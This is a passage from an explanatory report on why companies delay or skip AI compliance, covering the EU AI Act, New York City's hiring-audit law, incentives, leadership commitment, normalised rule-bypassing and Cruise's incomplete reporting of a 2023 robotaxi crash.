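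A project manager at an industry association suggested that companies could leave internal compliance for later and put their effort into the committees that write the technical standards, so that the standards would arrive sooner. This is a reasonable plan for a company that can spare an expert for committee work, but it does little for a nine-person start-up unless others finish the standards earlier.

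Lawo and colleagues infer that AI providers may adopt a "wait-and-see attitude". They support this with a remark that years of political negotiation had drained developers' capacity to innovate, but that remark is more about building products than postponing legal work. The interviewees mostly predicted what other companies would do. All seven were men who considered themselves experts, and only one was an engineer. Some of their organisations had started on the cheap parts of compliance, such as sorting products into the Act's risk categories or drawing flowcharts of the processes it affects. That fits the idea that companies do the inexpensive work early and postpone the rest.

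Hacker and colleagues conclude that some companies had become more calculating by the autumn of 2025, with some deliberately postponing full implementation until supervisory authorities are operating. Soeder wanted to know which duties Tiplu already had to meet and which it should postpone to concentrate on innovation. A manager at an industrial engineering company described weighing whether to go beyond the requirements, wait, or do the basics and hope that penalties would then be mild, but considered this way of thinking wrong.

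Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment AI company Empion, complained that firms that take the Act seriously lose out to others that "simply ignore it". Empion had begun risk analyses and system tests early anyway because it expected the Act to affect companies in its field.

These interviewees had reason to stress how hard the existing deadline was, because many of the companies wanted more time and the EU was then debating a postponement. The German AI Association had also given the researchers access to its networks.

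There is still little public evidence of what companies did after they got the extra time in July 2026. A representative of the software company SAP had told Hacker and colleagues that a delay would not mean telling the teams to relax, but the representative was predicting this while arguing for more time.

Some lawyers advise against waiting. IAPP (2025), an association for privacy professionals, reported on a panel in Dublin at which Ronan Davy, a lawyer at the AI developer Anthropic, told companies to accept that the rules would be ambiguous, build a compliance programme for the first day and expect to keep revising it. At the same event Emma Redmond, a lawyer at OpenAI, said that companies used to data protection law were better placed to meet the Act's requirements. Davy's advice is easier to follow for companies with large legal departments, for which early rework is a small expense.

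### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when employers have little reason to expect enforcement. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

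The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges whether its own hiring process fits this definition, so two employers could buy the same software and have different duties.

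*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how many audits and notices the public could find in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for those of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Including any found after follow-up emails to the employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 5% had posted an audit.

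The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without an audit might use no such tool, have never heard of the law, have decided its tool fell outside the definition, or still be looking for an auditor. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check these answers, so the researchers could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. They call this situation "null compliance".

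Some employers may have kept bad audit results to themselves. An audit reports impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. Only nine of 386 published ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study thought many, if not most, tools on the market would fail. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

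*Null Compliance* offers a financial explanation. A single violation that continues all year costs at most $547,500, whereas a published audit with a poor ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a much larger discrimination claim. Complying therefore creates a legal risk, which belongs under C in the formula. With a 1% chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty is $5,475, and the audit alone could easily cost more. The evidence is consistent with selective publication but, as the study acknowledges, doesn't prove it.

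In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's enforcement over the two years to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take the matter to the employer accused of the violation.

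The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, so its review covered employers that had tried to comply and left out those that had posted nothing. That gives employers another reason not to publish an audit.

Accounts differ on whether the department could act without a complaint. According to *Null Compliance*, the law relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. The department told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to work mainly from complaints. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

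This is the closest evidence to a test of the formula with p near zero, and most employers posted nothing, as the formula would predict. The test is imperfect because nobody knows how many employers the law covers, and there was no period of strict enforcement to compare with.

### When the chance of a sanction changes

Employers who put off compliance because they expected little enforcement may have to reconsider. In August, Cunningham and Witt warned in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that employers should not mistake limited enforcement for low exposure. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained more money, more staff and a new analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.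 Law firms earn money from such advice, so readers should discount their warnings somewhat, but the department's larger budget and new commissioner are facts.

An employer can't adjust as quickly as an agency can, because it needs time to find an auditor and collect data while daily penalties add up. An employer that has ignored the law since July 2023 has accumulated about 1,250 days of possible violations. At the top daily rate, that is roughly $1.9 million if the department could and would count every day. A yearly estimate of p made in 2024 would not have included this accumulated exposure.

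### Staying outside the rule

Companies can also avoid compliance costs by arranging their activities so that a duty doesn't apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". It sorts the strategies open to companies under the AI Act into three groups: keeping an activity outside the Act's scope, qualifying for an exemption, and staying out of a category with heavier duties.

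Some ways of avoiding a law still achieve its purpose. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, so its New York applicants no longer face them. But an employer that keeps the tool and writes in its hiring policy that the score never outweighs the interview may escape the law while recruiters keep following the ranking. Applicants then face the same risk as before and have less information about it.

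Hacker and colleagues found that some companies described their products in ways that made them seem less exposed to the EU AI Act, and put off a definite technical classification until the rules became clearer. Such a description costs little and lowers the chance of enforcement until someone tests it. If an authority later rejects it, the company may have to meet the full list of duties at short notice, with records suggesting that it expected the problem.

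### Whether waiting is reasonable

Companies that wait have some good arguments. Engineers who prepare a compliance file before the standard is published are partly guessing, and they could spend that time fixing a fault in the ranking that hurts applicants today. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Hacker and colleagues that authorities should hold off enforcement until standards and supervised test environments are ready. Becker doesn't recommend preventing every breach either. If a rule costs more than the harm it prevents, society is better off with less of it.

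But the company counts only its own costs in this calculation, not the applicants'. Suppose the hiring tool scores 50,000 people a year and has a flaw that wrongly pushes 1% of them off the shortlist. If each of those 500 people loses a chance worth €1,000, the yearly harm is €500,000. A test that would find the flaw costs €50,000, and the company's expected penalty is still €24,000. The company expects to save €26,000 by skipping the test, while the applicants lose about twenty times as much. Even if the tool had only a one-in-five chance of having such a flaw, the expected harm would be €100,000, twice the cost of the test.

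Bering objected to a formal delay because companies acting in good faith had little to fear in the first years. Authorities tend to be lenient when a law is new, and they would have too few staff to open many cases. A formal delay would also protect deliberate and very serious violations. Bering found it hypocritical for business interests to help cause delays and then cite them as grounds for reopening the discussion. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights organisation, was also sceptical of a general delay but could accept two years of milder enforcement for small and medium-sized companies, which would help the firms with the fewest lawyers without exempting the largest ones.

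Much of the disagreement depends on which duty a company is postponing. Waiting for the official template is sensible for the format of the technical documentation, provided the company leaves enough time to finish. The documentation still matters, despite the developers' low opinion of it, because an authority needs the file to find out whether a tool harms people. The case for waiting is weak for bias testing, because anti-discrimination law already applies to the hiring tool and Article 4a now covers the sensitive data that the tests may need. Later testing also can't give people wrongly rejected in 2026 another chance at those jobs, whereas the company can still write its missing file in 2027.

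## What leaders reward and who can stop a release

The cost formula treats a company as a single decision-maker, but a release depends on people whose own gains and losses differ from the company's. The maker of hiring software with a turnover of €40 million, for example, saves €124,000 a year by complying once a large customer insists on proof of compliance. Suppose its product manager will get a €10,000 bonus for launching a new scoring model by 30 June, and a proper bias test would delay the launch until mid-July. Running the test would cost the manager the bonus, while the saving would go to the company. If an authority fines the company for skipping the test, the fine may come two years later, after the manager has moved to another job.

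Senior managers decide what earns that bonus, and whether anybody can hold back the model until the test is complete.

### What leadership commitment consists of

Leadership commitment means what senior managers do to make compliance a priority. Outsiders can't observe how much a chief executive cares about the law, but with access to the company they could check for six specific things, which might look like this at the hiring company.

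| Part of commitment | What an outsider could check | How it can be empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated principle | The chief executive tells staff that the tool must treat applicants fairly | It names no task |
| Written policy | Every new scoring model needs a bias test | Nobody checks whether the test took place |
| Budget | This year's plan includes money and engineers' time for the test | The team has to take the time from feature work |
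| Targets and promotion | The product manager's bonus depends on the test as well as the launch date | The target counts reports, whatever they contain |
| Authority to block a release | A compliance officer can hold back a model | The officer reports to the person who wants to launch it |
| Leaders' own choices | The last time a test and a launch date clashed, the date moved | Leaders grant an exception every time |

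A chief executive can announce a principle in one email, but delaying a launch may lose a customer. A company that stops after the first two rows may be sincere, but its product manager still loses the bonus for running the test.

A nine-person start-up may have no written policy or compliance officer, but a founder who postpones a launch to finish a bias test has shown more commitment than a large company whose policy nobody follows. Staff probably learn most about a leader's commitment when a launch date conflicts with compliance work, because the leader can't satisfy both. Outsiders rarely hear about these conflicts, so surveys tend to ask about easier parts of commitment, such as having a written policy.

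### What earns a product manager a promotion

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied what helps or stops product managers who want to use generative AI responsibly. "Responsible AI" is a loose term for practices meant to make AI fair, safe, private and transparent, most of them voluntary. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Most survey respondents lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Google funded the study.

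Respondents could tick any number of challenges that they or their team had faced:

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like | 77% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46% |
| Lack of training | 39% |
| Lack of incentives | 37% |
| None | 27% |

The percentages may be unreliable because the shares for "lack of clarity" and "none" add up to more than 100%. Either at least 12 people ticked both, or the data contain an error.

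In *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use* (Smith et al., 2025), only 19% of respondents reported clear incentives to use AI responsibly. At least 44% neither reported clear incentives nor named their absence as a challenge. Some may not have known what their employer offered, and others may never have expected a reward for this kind of work.

One product manager interviewed said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to move forward would be a disaster for the company. Another thought that management has to tell employees how it will measure them, because otherwise everyone looks at targets for growth and speed. In the survey, people who named a lack of incentives as a challenge rated business pressure as a bigger obstacle (4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among the others), according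 to *Gen AI Survey Report*, an unsigned analysis that appears to use the same data.

Interviewees also described diffused responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else has dealt with a problem. This was more common in large companies with many specialised teams. One product manager mentioned the teams and bureaucracy a product passes through before release, and trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool as responsible.

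Earlier research had described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product ships, because engineers and ethics staff saw them that way. The product managers saw themselves as guardrails, who uphold standards that more senior managers set. At the hiring company, an engineer who notices a problem with the scores might leave the decision to the product manager, who leaves it to the head of product, who believes the compliance department has approved the model. The compliance department may never have heard of the model, so the company could break a rule without anyone having decided to.

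Recording who approved what makes it easier for product managers to check that colleagues have approved the data, instead of assuming it. One interviewee's company has a tool in which product managers register the data they want to use, its licence terms and how it was collected. Each approved request gets a number that goes into the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff can look it up.

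### What the odds ratios mean

Respondents also ticked which of these their organisation had: principles, a policy on generative AI, clear incentives, or leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI. Smith and colleagues tested whether people who ticked each item were more likely to report each of eight practices, such as bias testing or training. They used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, adjusted for company size and industry, and gave the results as odds ratios.

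| What the organisation has | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders who have expressed commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (training) |
| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |
| Clear incentives | 1.55 (data privacy; transparency) | 4.14 (audits) |

A ratio above 1 means that the practice is more common where the condition exists. All the ratios except two are statistically significant, meaning they are unlikely to be due to chance. The two exceptions link incentives to data privacy and to transparency measures such as documenting a model.

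An odds ratio compares the odds of a practice in two groups, where the odds are the share of firms that follow it divided by the share that don't. An odds ratio of 14.44 therefore doesn't mean that the practice is 14.44 times as common. Suppose 5% of firms without a policy do adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Their odds are 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 for firms with a policy, and 0.76 / (1 + 0.76) is about 43%. That is roughly nine times the share among firms without a policy. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of shares is wider for common practices. If 40% of firms without a policy did the testing, the same odds ratio would imply 91% of firms with one, little more than twice the share.

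Smith and colleagues describe some practices in their abstract as up to fourteen times more likely. Smith's World Economic Forum article similarly reports that product managers with AI principles and leadership support are 2.4 times more likely to adopt safeguards such as checking for bias. In *Gen AI Survey Report*, 2.38 is the odds ratio for bias testing, which 22% of respondents did without committed leaders and 41% did with them. Respondents with committed leaders were therefore 1.8 times as likely to test for bias.

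*Gen AI Report 2*, another unsigned analysis of what appears to be the same survey, gives figures for other practices that can be converted the same way. The percentages below are not adjusted for company size or industry.

| Practice | Without committed leaders | With committed leaders | Times as common | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of generative AI tools | 15% | 40% | 2.6 | 3.7 |
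| Bias testing | 22% | 41% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Adversarial testing | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Protecting data privacy | 40% | 56% | 1.4 | 1.9 |

These differences are still large. They also show that most respondents with committed leaders did no audits and no bias testing.

The odds ratio of 14.44 is probably the least reliable in the study, because only 43 respondents did adversarial testing. The figures in *Gen AI Report 2* work out to about 5% of respondents without a policy and 29% of those with one, an odds ratio of 7.3. The published ratio is twice as high because it is adjusted for company size and industry. That adjustment spreads the 43 people over many small groups, which can push an odds ratio far too high.

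In Smith and colleagues' survey, clear incentives had the strongest link with audits, which 49% of respondents with such incentives did, compared with 20% of those without. Privacy protection was also more common among those with incentives, at 56% compared with 45%. Fewer than 60 people had clear incentives, too few to tell whether this 11-point difference was real. The lack of a significant result therefore doesn't show that incentives make no difference to privacy. This weakens Smith and colleagues' interpretation that product managers can protect data privacy or document a model on their own initiative, while audits need incentives and wider support.

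The four conditions are also hard to separate. A company with an AI policy often has principles and committed leaders as well. The published ratios are mostly close to those in *Gen AI Report 2*, which tests each condition separately, so the ratio for a policy probably includes some of the effect of everything else such a company does.

The survey measures voluntary practices more than compliance with the law. None of the eight practices is itself a legal duty, although bias testing and documentation come close to what Articles 10 and 11 of the AI Act require. Respondents reported what they did "when using gen AI tools", which includes writing marketing texts with a chatbot. Only 49% were product managers, and 24% worked in product marketing.

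Each person reported both the employer's conditions and their own practices at the same time. Someone who thinks well of an employer may tick more boxes of both kinds, so a link between commitment and better results does not by itself show that one causes the other. Leadership commitment was a single tick box for leaders who had "expressed" it, which corresponds to the stated principle in the table of six parts. The researchers asked about incentives but included no box for budget, the authority to block a release, or what leaders did when a deadline was at risk.

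### Trusting that a supplier has complied

Responsibility can also diffuse across companies. The hiring company might buy the component that reads CVs from one supplier, a language model from another and training data from a third. The AI Act holds the provider responsible for the whole tool, wherever its parts come from.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK who worked in fields such as data analysis, cybersecurity and customer support. Ten said their companies had to have "blind faith" in third parties' compliance, and 11 saw too much reliance on good faith and assumptions in general. Some said they couldn't verify how a supplier worked even by visiting it. One couldn't assure clients that the company's AI systems were secure, because the company could get no assurance that its own suppliers were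 secure.

Four interviewees worried about data vendors that falsely claim to have people's consent. A vendor can mix records with and without consent and sell them as compliant with data protection law, and the buyer has no reliable way to find out. A product manager in Smith and colleagues' interviews similarly complained that AI developers disclose too little for a buyer to know what biases their models have.

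A buyer can still check some things without the supplier's help. The hiring company could give the CV reader pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and compare the results, so it can't blame the supplier's secrecy if it skips this test. The test can't show whether applicants agreed to the use of their data. For that, the company needs records from the supplier and a contract that penalises false records.

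Some interviewees said that departments within a company similarly did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially its documentation, and thought another department should handle it. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Three said their companies had set up AI councils or steering committees, which bring several departments together.

McCormack and colleagues also heard about problems at companies that do reward compliance. Bonuses often depended on company objectives such as obtaining a certificate, so employees had a financial reason to do the bare minimum or even lie to get it. Auditors, whom the company pays, sometimes discussed problems with the company before writing their official report. A product manager who receives a bonus for a certificate has an incentive to pass the audit, but not necessarily to find out whether the hiring tool is fair.

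The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and the sample included no machine-learning engineers. The counts measure how many interviewees raised a concern, not how often suppliers break the rules. The researchers did not observe the practices in the examples of lying and lenient auditing, which come from interviewees' accounts.

### Staff who have to persuade

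A company can appoint people to work on responsible AI without giving them power over a release. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people doing this work at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteers who did it on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Performance reviews did not count the work, and some volunteers had trouble describing it in their evaluations. In several organisations, leaders set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go live.

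Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found a similar situation in larger technology companies a few years later. They conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics, and described how three features of these companies worked against them:

- **Launch dates.** Leaders set them with investors' expectations in mind. Ethics staff had no budget of their own for a fairness test or a better dataset, so they sometimes asked product teams to pay from project funds. Product managers resisted recommendations that would delay a launch.
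- **Targets.** Teams worked towards a central measure such as revenue or monthly users, and individual careers depended on it. One interviewee had heard that getting the chief executive to include fairness among these measures would have "changed everything".
- **Reorganisations.** Staff who rely on persuasion need personal contacts, and companies kept moving people between teams. One intern had three bosses in three months.

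A former employee of a large technology company said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team when it stood in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside the ethics team, whose part of the company academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias. The director had never needed to consult the fairness specialists because each team had its own standards and launch reviews. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

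Both studies may be too negative, because people who feel ignored may be more willing to talk to researchers. But some of the worst cases may also be missing, since Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Both studies also concern ethics work that was mostly voluntary, whereas a compliance officer can point to a statute and a fine. Ali's interviewees said that colleagues in privacy and security had more formal checks than they did.

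Senior leaders may put financial targets first even when they know about a model's bias and can't assume that somebody else has dealt with it. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues how companies in sectors such as finance and insurance choose between profit and bias. Analysts prepare versions of a model that use different customer information, and senior leaders pick one according to their financial targets.

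### The power to hold back a release

Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups discussed what would help an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to oversight committees and board members, to have a veto that other considerations could not override. A small minority of Ali's interviewees already had something similar at their companies. These companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any product that the assessment classed as a sensitive use.

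Suppose that in January 2028 a bias test shows that the hiring company's new model ranks applicants over 55 below equally qualified younger ones. If the compliance officer can only advise, they write to the head of product, who weighs the warning against the launch date and may release the model anyway. If the officer can block releases, the model waits until somebody fixes the flaw or the chief executive signs an exception. The officer has the same knowledge and opinion in both cases, but with the power to block, the people who want the release have to do the persuading.

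A veto also has drawbacks. A compliance officer gets the blame for a violation but no credit for a successful feature, so they may block too many releases. Teams may describe large changes as minor to avoid review. Like any release gate, a veto can also delay an urgent fix.

Written exceptions deal with urgent cases, provided that the person who signs them does not have a bonus that depends on the launch. They also leave a record, so an auditor could count how often leaders approved a release against advice. A company with no blocked releases and no exceptions is harder to judge. Its teams may have involved the compliance officer early and fixed problems in time, or the officer may never have dared to object.

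### What has changed since the early studies

The law has changed most since Rakova and Ali did their interviews, which took place before the EU adopted the AI Act. Ali's interviewees agreed that regulation would push leaders to take the interviewees' work seriously, especially if it carried fines. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. This duty starts in December 2027 for the hiring company. It should make it harder for everyone to assume that another department is in charge, though it doesn't oblige the company to give a compliance officer a veto.

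Support inside companies has improved less evenly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners from a six-year period and found that practitioners still face limited training, uneven support from their organisations and a lack of help that fits their daily work.

Even a good governance team can have little effect on a company's products if using the team's help is optional. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation with well-structured processes for responsible AI ("RAI") and a team that actively coached its colleagues. Staff outside the team largely ignored the assessment templates, and one developer would use them only if the organisation made them mandatory. When the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, a data scientist immediately said there were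 none.

At the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, the governance officer had been working alone to translate the legal requirements and argue for them while the company was trying to launch products. The workshop made this work visible to the rest of the team, but the officer still had final responsibility for compliance.

Leaders of the largest AI developers have recently made public commitments, mostly about the safety of their most capable models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. In the same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. With this access, evaluators can find a problem before a release, but they can't stop the release through access alone.

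## How company culture makes skipping compliance normal

A compliance officer with the power to block a release is unlikely to use it if everyone remembers that the last officer who did so lost their job. Memories like this make up much of a company's compliance culture, the shared and mostly unwritten sense of which rules people really have to follow. Because "culture" is a vague word, it helps to define it by things an outsider could check. At the hiring company, these might include the following.

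| What to compare | How to find out | What an outsider might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is written | Read the policy and the release checklist | Every new scoring model needs a bias test |
| What people say | Sit in on planning meetings | "We'll test it after launch, as usual" |
| What people expect | Ask employees separately what would happen to someone who delayed a launch for the test | "It would come up in their performance review" |

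The last row is the most useful. If ten employees make the same prediction when asked separately, they share an expectation that probably guides what they do. If their predictions all differ, the company has no settled culture on this point.

Culture differs from leadership commitment and can lag behind it. A new chief executive might postpone a launch so that the team can finish a bias test, but employees who spent five years watching products launch with tests unfinished may still expect trouble if they ask for a delay a month later.

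Company culture also differs from individual attitudes. All ten employees on a team might believe that bias tests matter, yet each might skip one because they expect the other nine to resent the delay. A survey asking whether compliance is important would get ten positive answers and miss the problem.

### How an exception becomes a habit

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how a group gets used to breaking its own standards. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the remaining safety margin sufficient, and let the shuttle fly again. Every safe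 return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", meaning that people come to see a departure from the standard as normal.

Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Normalisation differs from deciding that a fine is cheaper than complying, because people don't think there is much risk and so never decide to take it.

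At the hiring company, the same process might take half a year:

1. **A shortcut under a deadline.** In June a customer is waiting for a new scoring model, and the two-week bias test won't fit. The product manager releases the model and writes "test to follow" in the backlog.
2. **No visible harm.** Nobody complains. The applicants whom the model wrongly ranked low get the same rejection email as everybody else.
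3. **Repetition.** In September the product manager does it again, this time with a precedent. The plan for the December release leaves out the two weeks altogether, since the last two releases did without them.
4. **A new norm.** An engineer who joins in January learns the release routine from colleagues, and the routine contains no bias test. Anybody who wants one has to ask for a later date and justify it.

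The written policy has stayed the same. The schedule change is probably the hardest part to reverse, because the team would have to add back two weeks that its customers and managers no longer expect it to need.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that one model in five has a flaw that a bias test would have found, and that one flawed model in twenty leads to a complaint that reaches the team. After five untested releases, there is a 67% chance that at least one model was flawed, but a 95% chance that the team has received no complaints. The shuttle engineers could inspect the seals after a flight, whereas a team that skips its bias test has no comparable evidence to examine.

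Normalisation also makes it harder to tell whether people are deprioritising a duty or don't know about it. The product manager knew about the bias test in June and put the launch first, but the engineer who arrives in January may never have heard of it. An auditor who interviewed only the engineer would find that they didn't know about the test and might recommend training, which would do little about the missing two weeks.

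### How common bypassing is

Two recent studies asked people whether their organisations bypass AI rules. The rules in both are company policies, which may be stricter or looser than the law.

Neumann, Bischof and colleagues (2026), in *Between Policy and Practice*, interviewed 17 people at three German organisations between March and May 2025 and read their internal guidelines on generative AI. Four interviewees worked at a software site of a large car manufacturer, six at a software company with about 150 employees, and seven at an eight-person consultancy. The study covers the AI tools staff use in their own work, such as ChatGPT for drafting requirements, but does not examine whether the products they build meet legal duties.

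The car manufacturer's compliance department and top management decide which tools to license, and they had not approved ChatGPT. Staff used it anyway, under an informal agreement that developers did so in their "private time". Describing it this way made the practice acceptable without changing it, much as NASA's engineers had come to describe damaged seals as an acceptable risk.

The software company had a more detailed policy. It sorted AI tools by the risk levels of the AI Act, listed approved ones, and required two authorised people to review any AI-generated content and approve it by email. ChatGPT was not licensed there either, yet staff used it more than any other tool. The policy also promised at least two training sessions a year, but interviewees either hadn't heard of them or said that they only explained the policy. Some interviewees at the organisations studied worried that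 using AI might lead to awkward questions from their supervisors, especially if they had no results to show. Expectations like this, which appear in the last row of the table above, give people a reason not to mention that they use AI.

Neumann and colleagues mainly blame the rules. They argue that the organisations turned legal requirements into policies without considering how people work, so employees had to choose between complying and being productive. Requiring two email approvals for every AI-generated snippet of code would slow a team down. If that is the whole explanation, the company can fix the problem by improving the rule, without changing its culture.

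The study doesn't report how many people bypassed a policy, how often they did so, or how often staff skipped the two-person review. It is also unclear whether the car manufacturer had a rule to break, because the paper describes ChatGPT as unapproved in some passages and as "not explicitly regulated" in another. Schrader and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, cite this study as research on bypassed policies. Their summary fits the two larger organisations better than the consultancy, which had licensed ChatGPT and had no comparable approval process to bypass.

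EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion and announced the results in September (EY, 2026; Neely, 2026). In *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, Neely reports that 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, and 47% acknowledged that it had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deadline for deploying AI. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, also gives 47% for decision-makers who knew of a bypass. If both percentages refer to all 202 people, at least 45% reported both a policy and a bypass at their company.

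Neely's summary doesn't make clear whether the 47% refers to all respondents or only to the 91% whose companies were testing or using AI agents, so it represents either about 86 or about 95 people. More importantly, "at some point" could refer to a single emergency, a routine, or an exception that a senior manager properly signed. The survey therefore shows that the first step towards a habit is common at large companies, but not how many of them have formed the habit.

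The true share could be higher than 47%, because executives don't hear about every shortcut. In the same survey, 26% conceded that their companies could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. But EY has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells risk, audit and assurance services. Jackson and McLain (2026) wrote EY's article on the survey, *AI governance has entered its next phase*, and one of them leads the firm's AI work on technology risk in the Americas. The survey also found that 92% of organisations that put their AI through a formal assurance review discovered problems, a finding that helps promote such reviews. The 47% may still be accurate, but a survey by a firm that doesn't sell these services would be more convincing.

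### What Cruise left out

Surveys can't show how people inside a company talk themselves out of a duty. One of the most detailed public records of this is about Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company that was about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). After a crash in October 2023, the two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state.

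On the evening of 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

A Cruise engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved again after the impact. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company briefed the authorities that day. Cruise planned to show a 45-second video at the briefings and answer questions. The engineer who played it was working from home, and his internet connection kept failing.

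| Contact on 3 October | What Cruise did | What the officials learned about the dragging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayor's office | Played the video, with connection problems | The adviser apparently noticed the car move again but asked nothing about dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Played the video, which cut out | Nothing in the meeting; Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
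| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Played or tried to play the video | They left without realising that it had happened |
| Public Utilities Commission | Gave prepared talking points by phone | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Played the video without problems | They saw the car move, asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it |

Cruise did not raise the dragging in any of these conversations. Its staff had discussed it beforehand, and notes from preparing for the NHTSA meeting record a senior lawyer's view that it was the "biggest issue candidly". After that meeting, another lawyer who had attended wrote that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and expected questions once NHTSA received the full version. Nobody from Cruise called the officials to explain what they had missed. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately,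 even after senior communications staff knew otherwise.

The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to blame on a bad connection. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes within a day and to describe what happened before, during and after them. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, submitted that afternoon, and its second, a week later. The third, filed in November after GM had urged Cruise to review its reporting, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward.

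A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted the first report. The lawyer who had noticed the video cut out suggested changes to the draft but didn't add the dragging. When an employee later asked why Cruise had left out the car's second movement, the same lawyer drafted a reply that called the omission consistent with "our usual practice", and the deputy general counsel approved the wording. Cruise never sent the reply. An employee who had set up the NHTSA reporting system but was on holiday at the time of the crash thought the report should have included everything.

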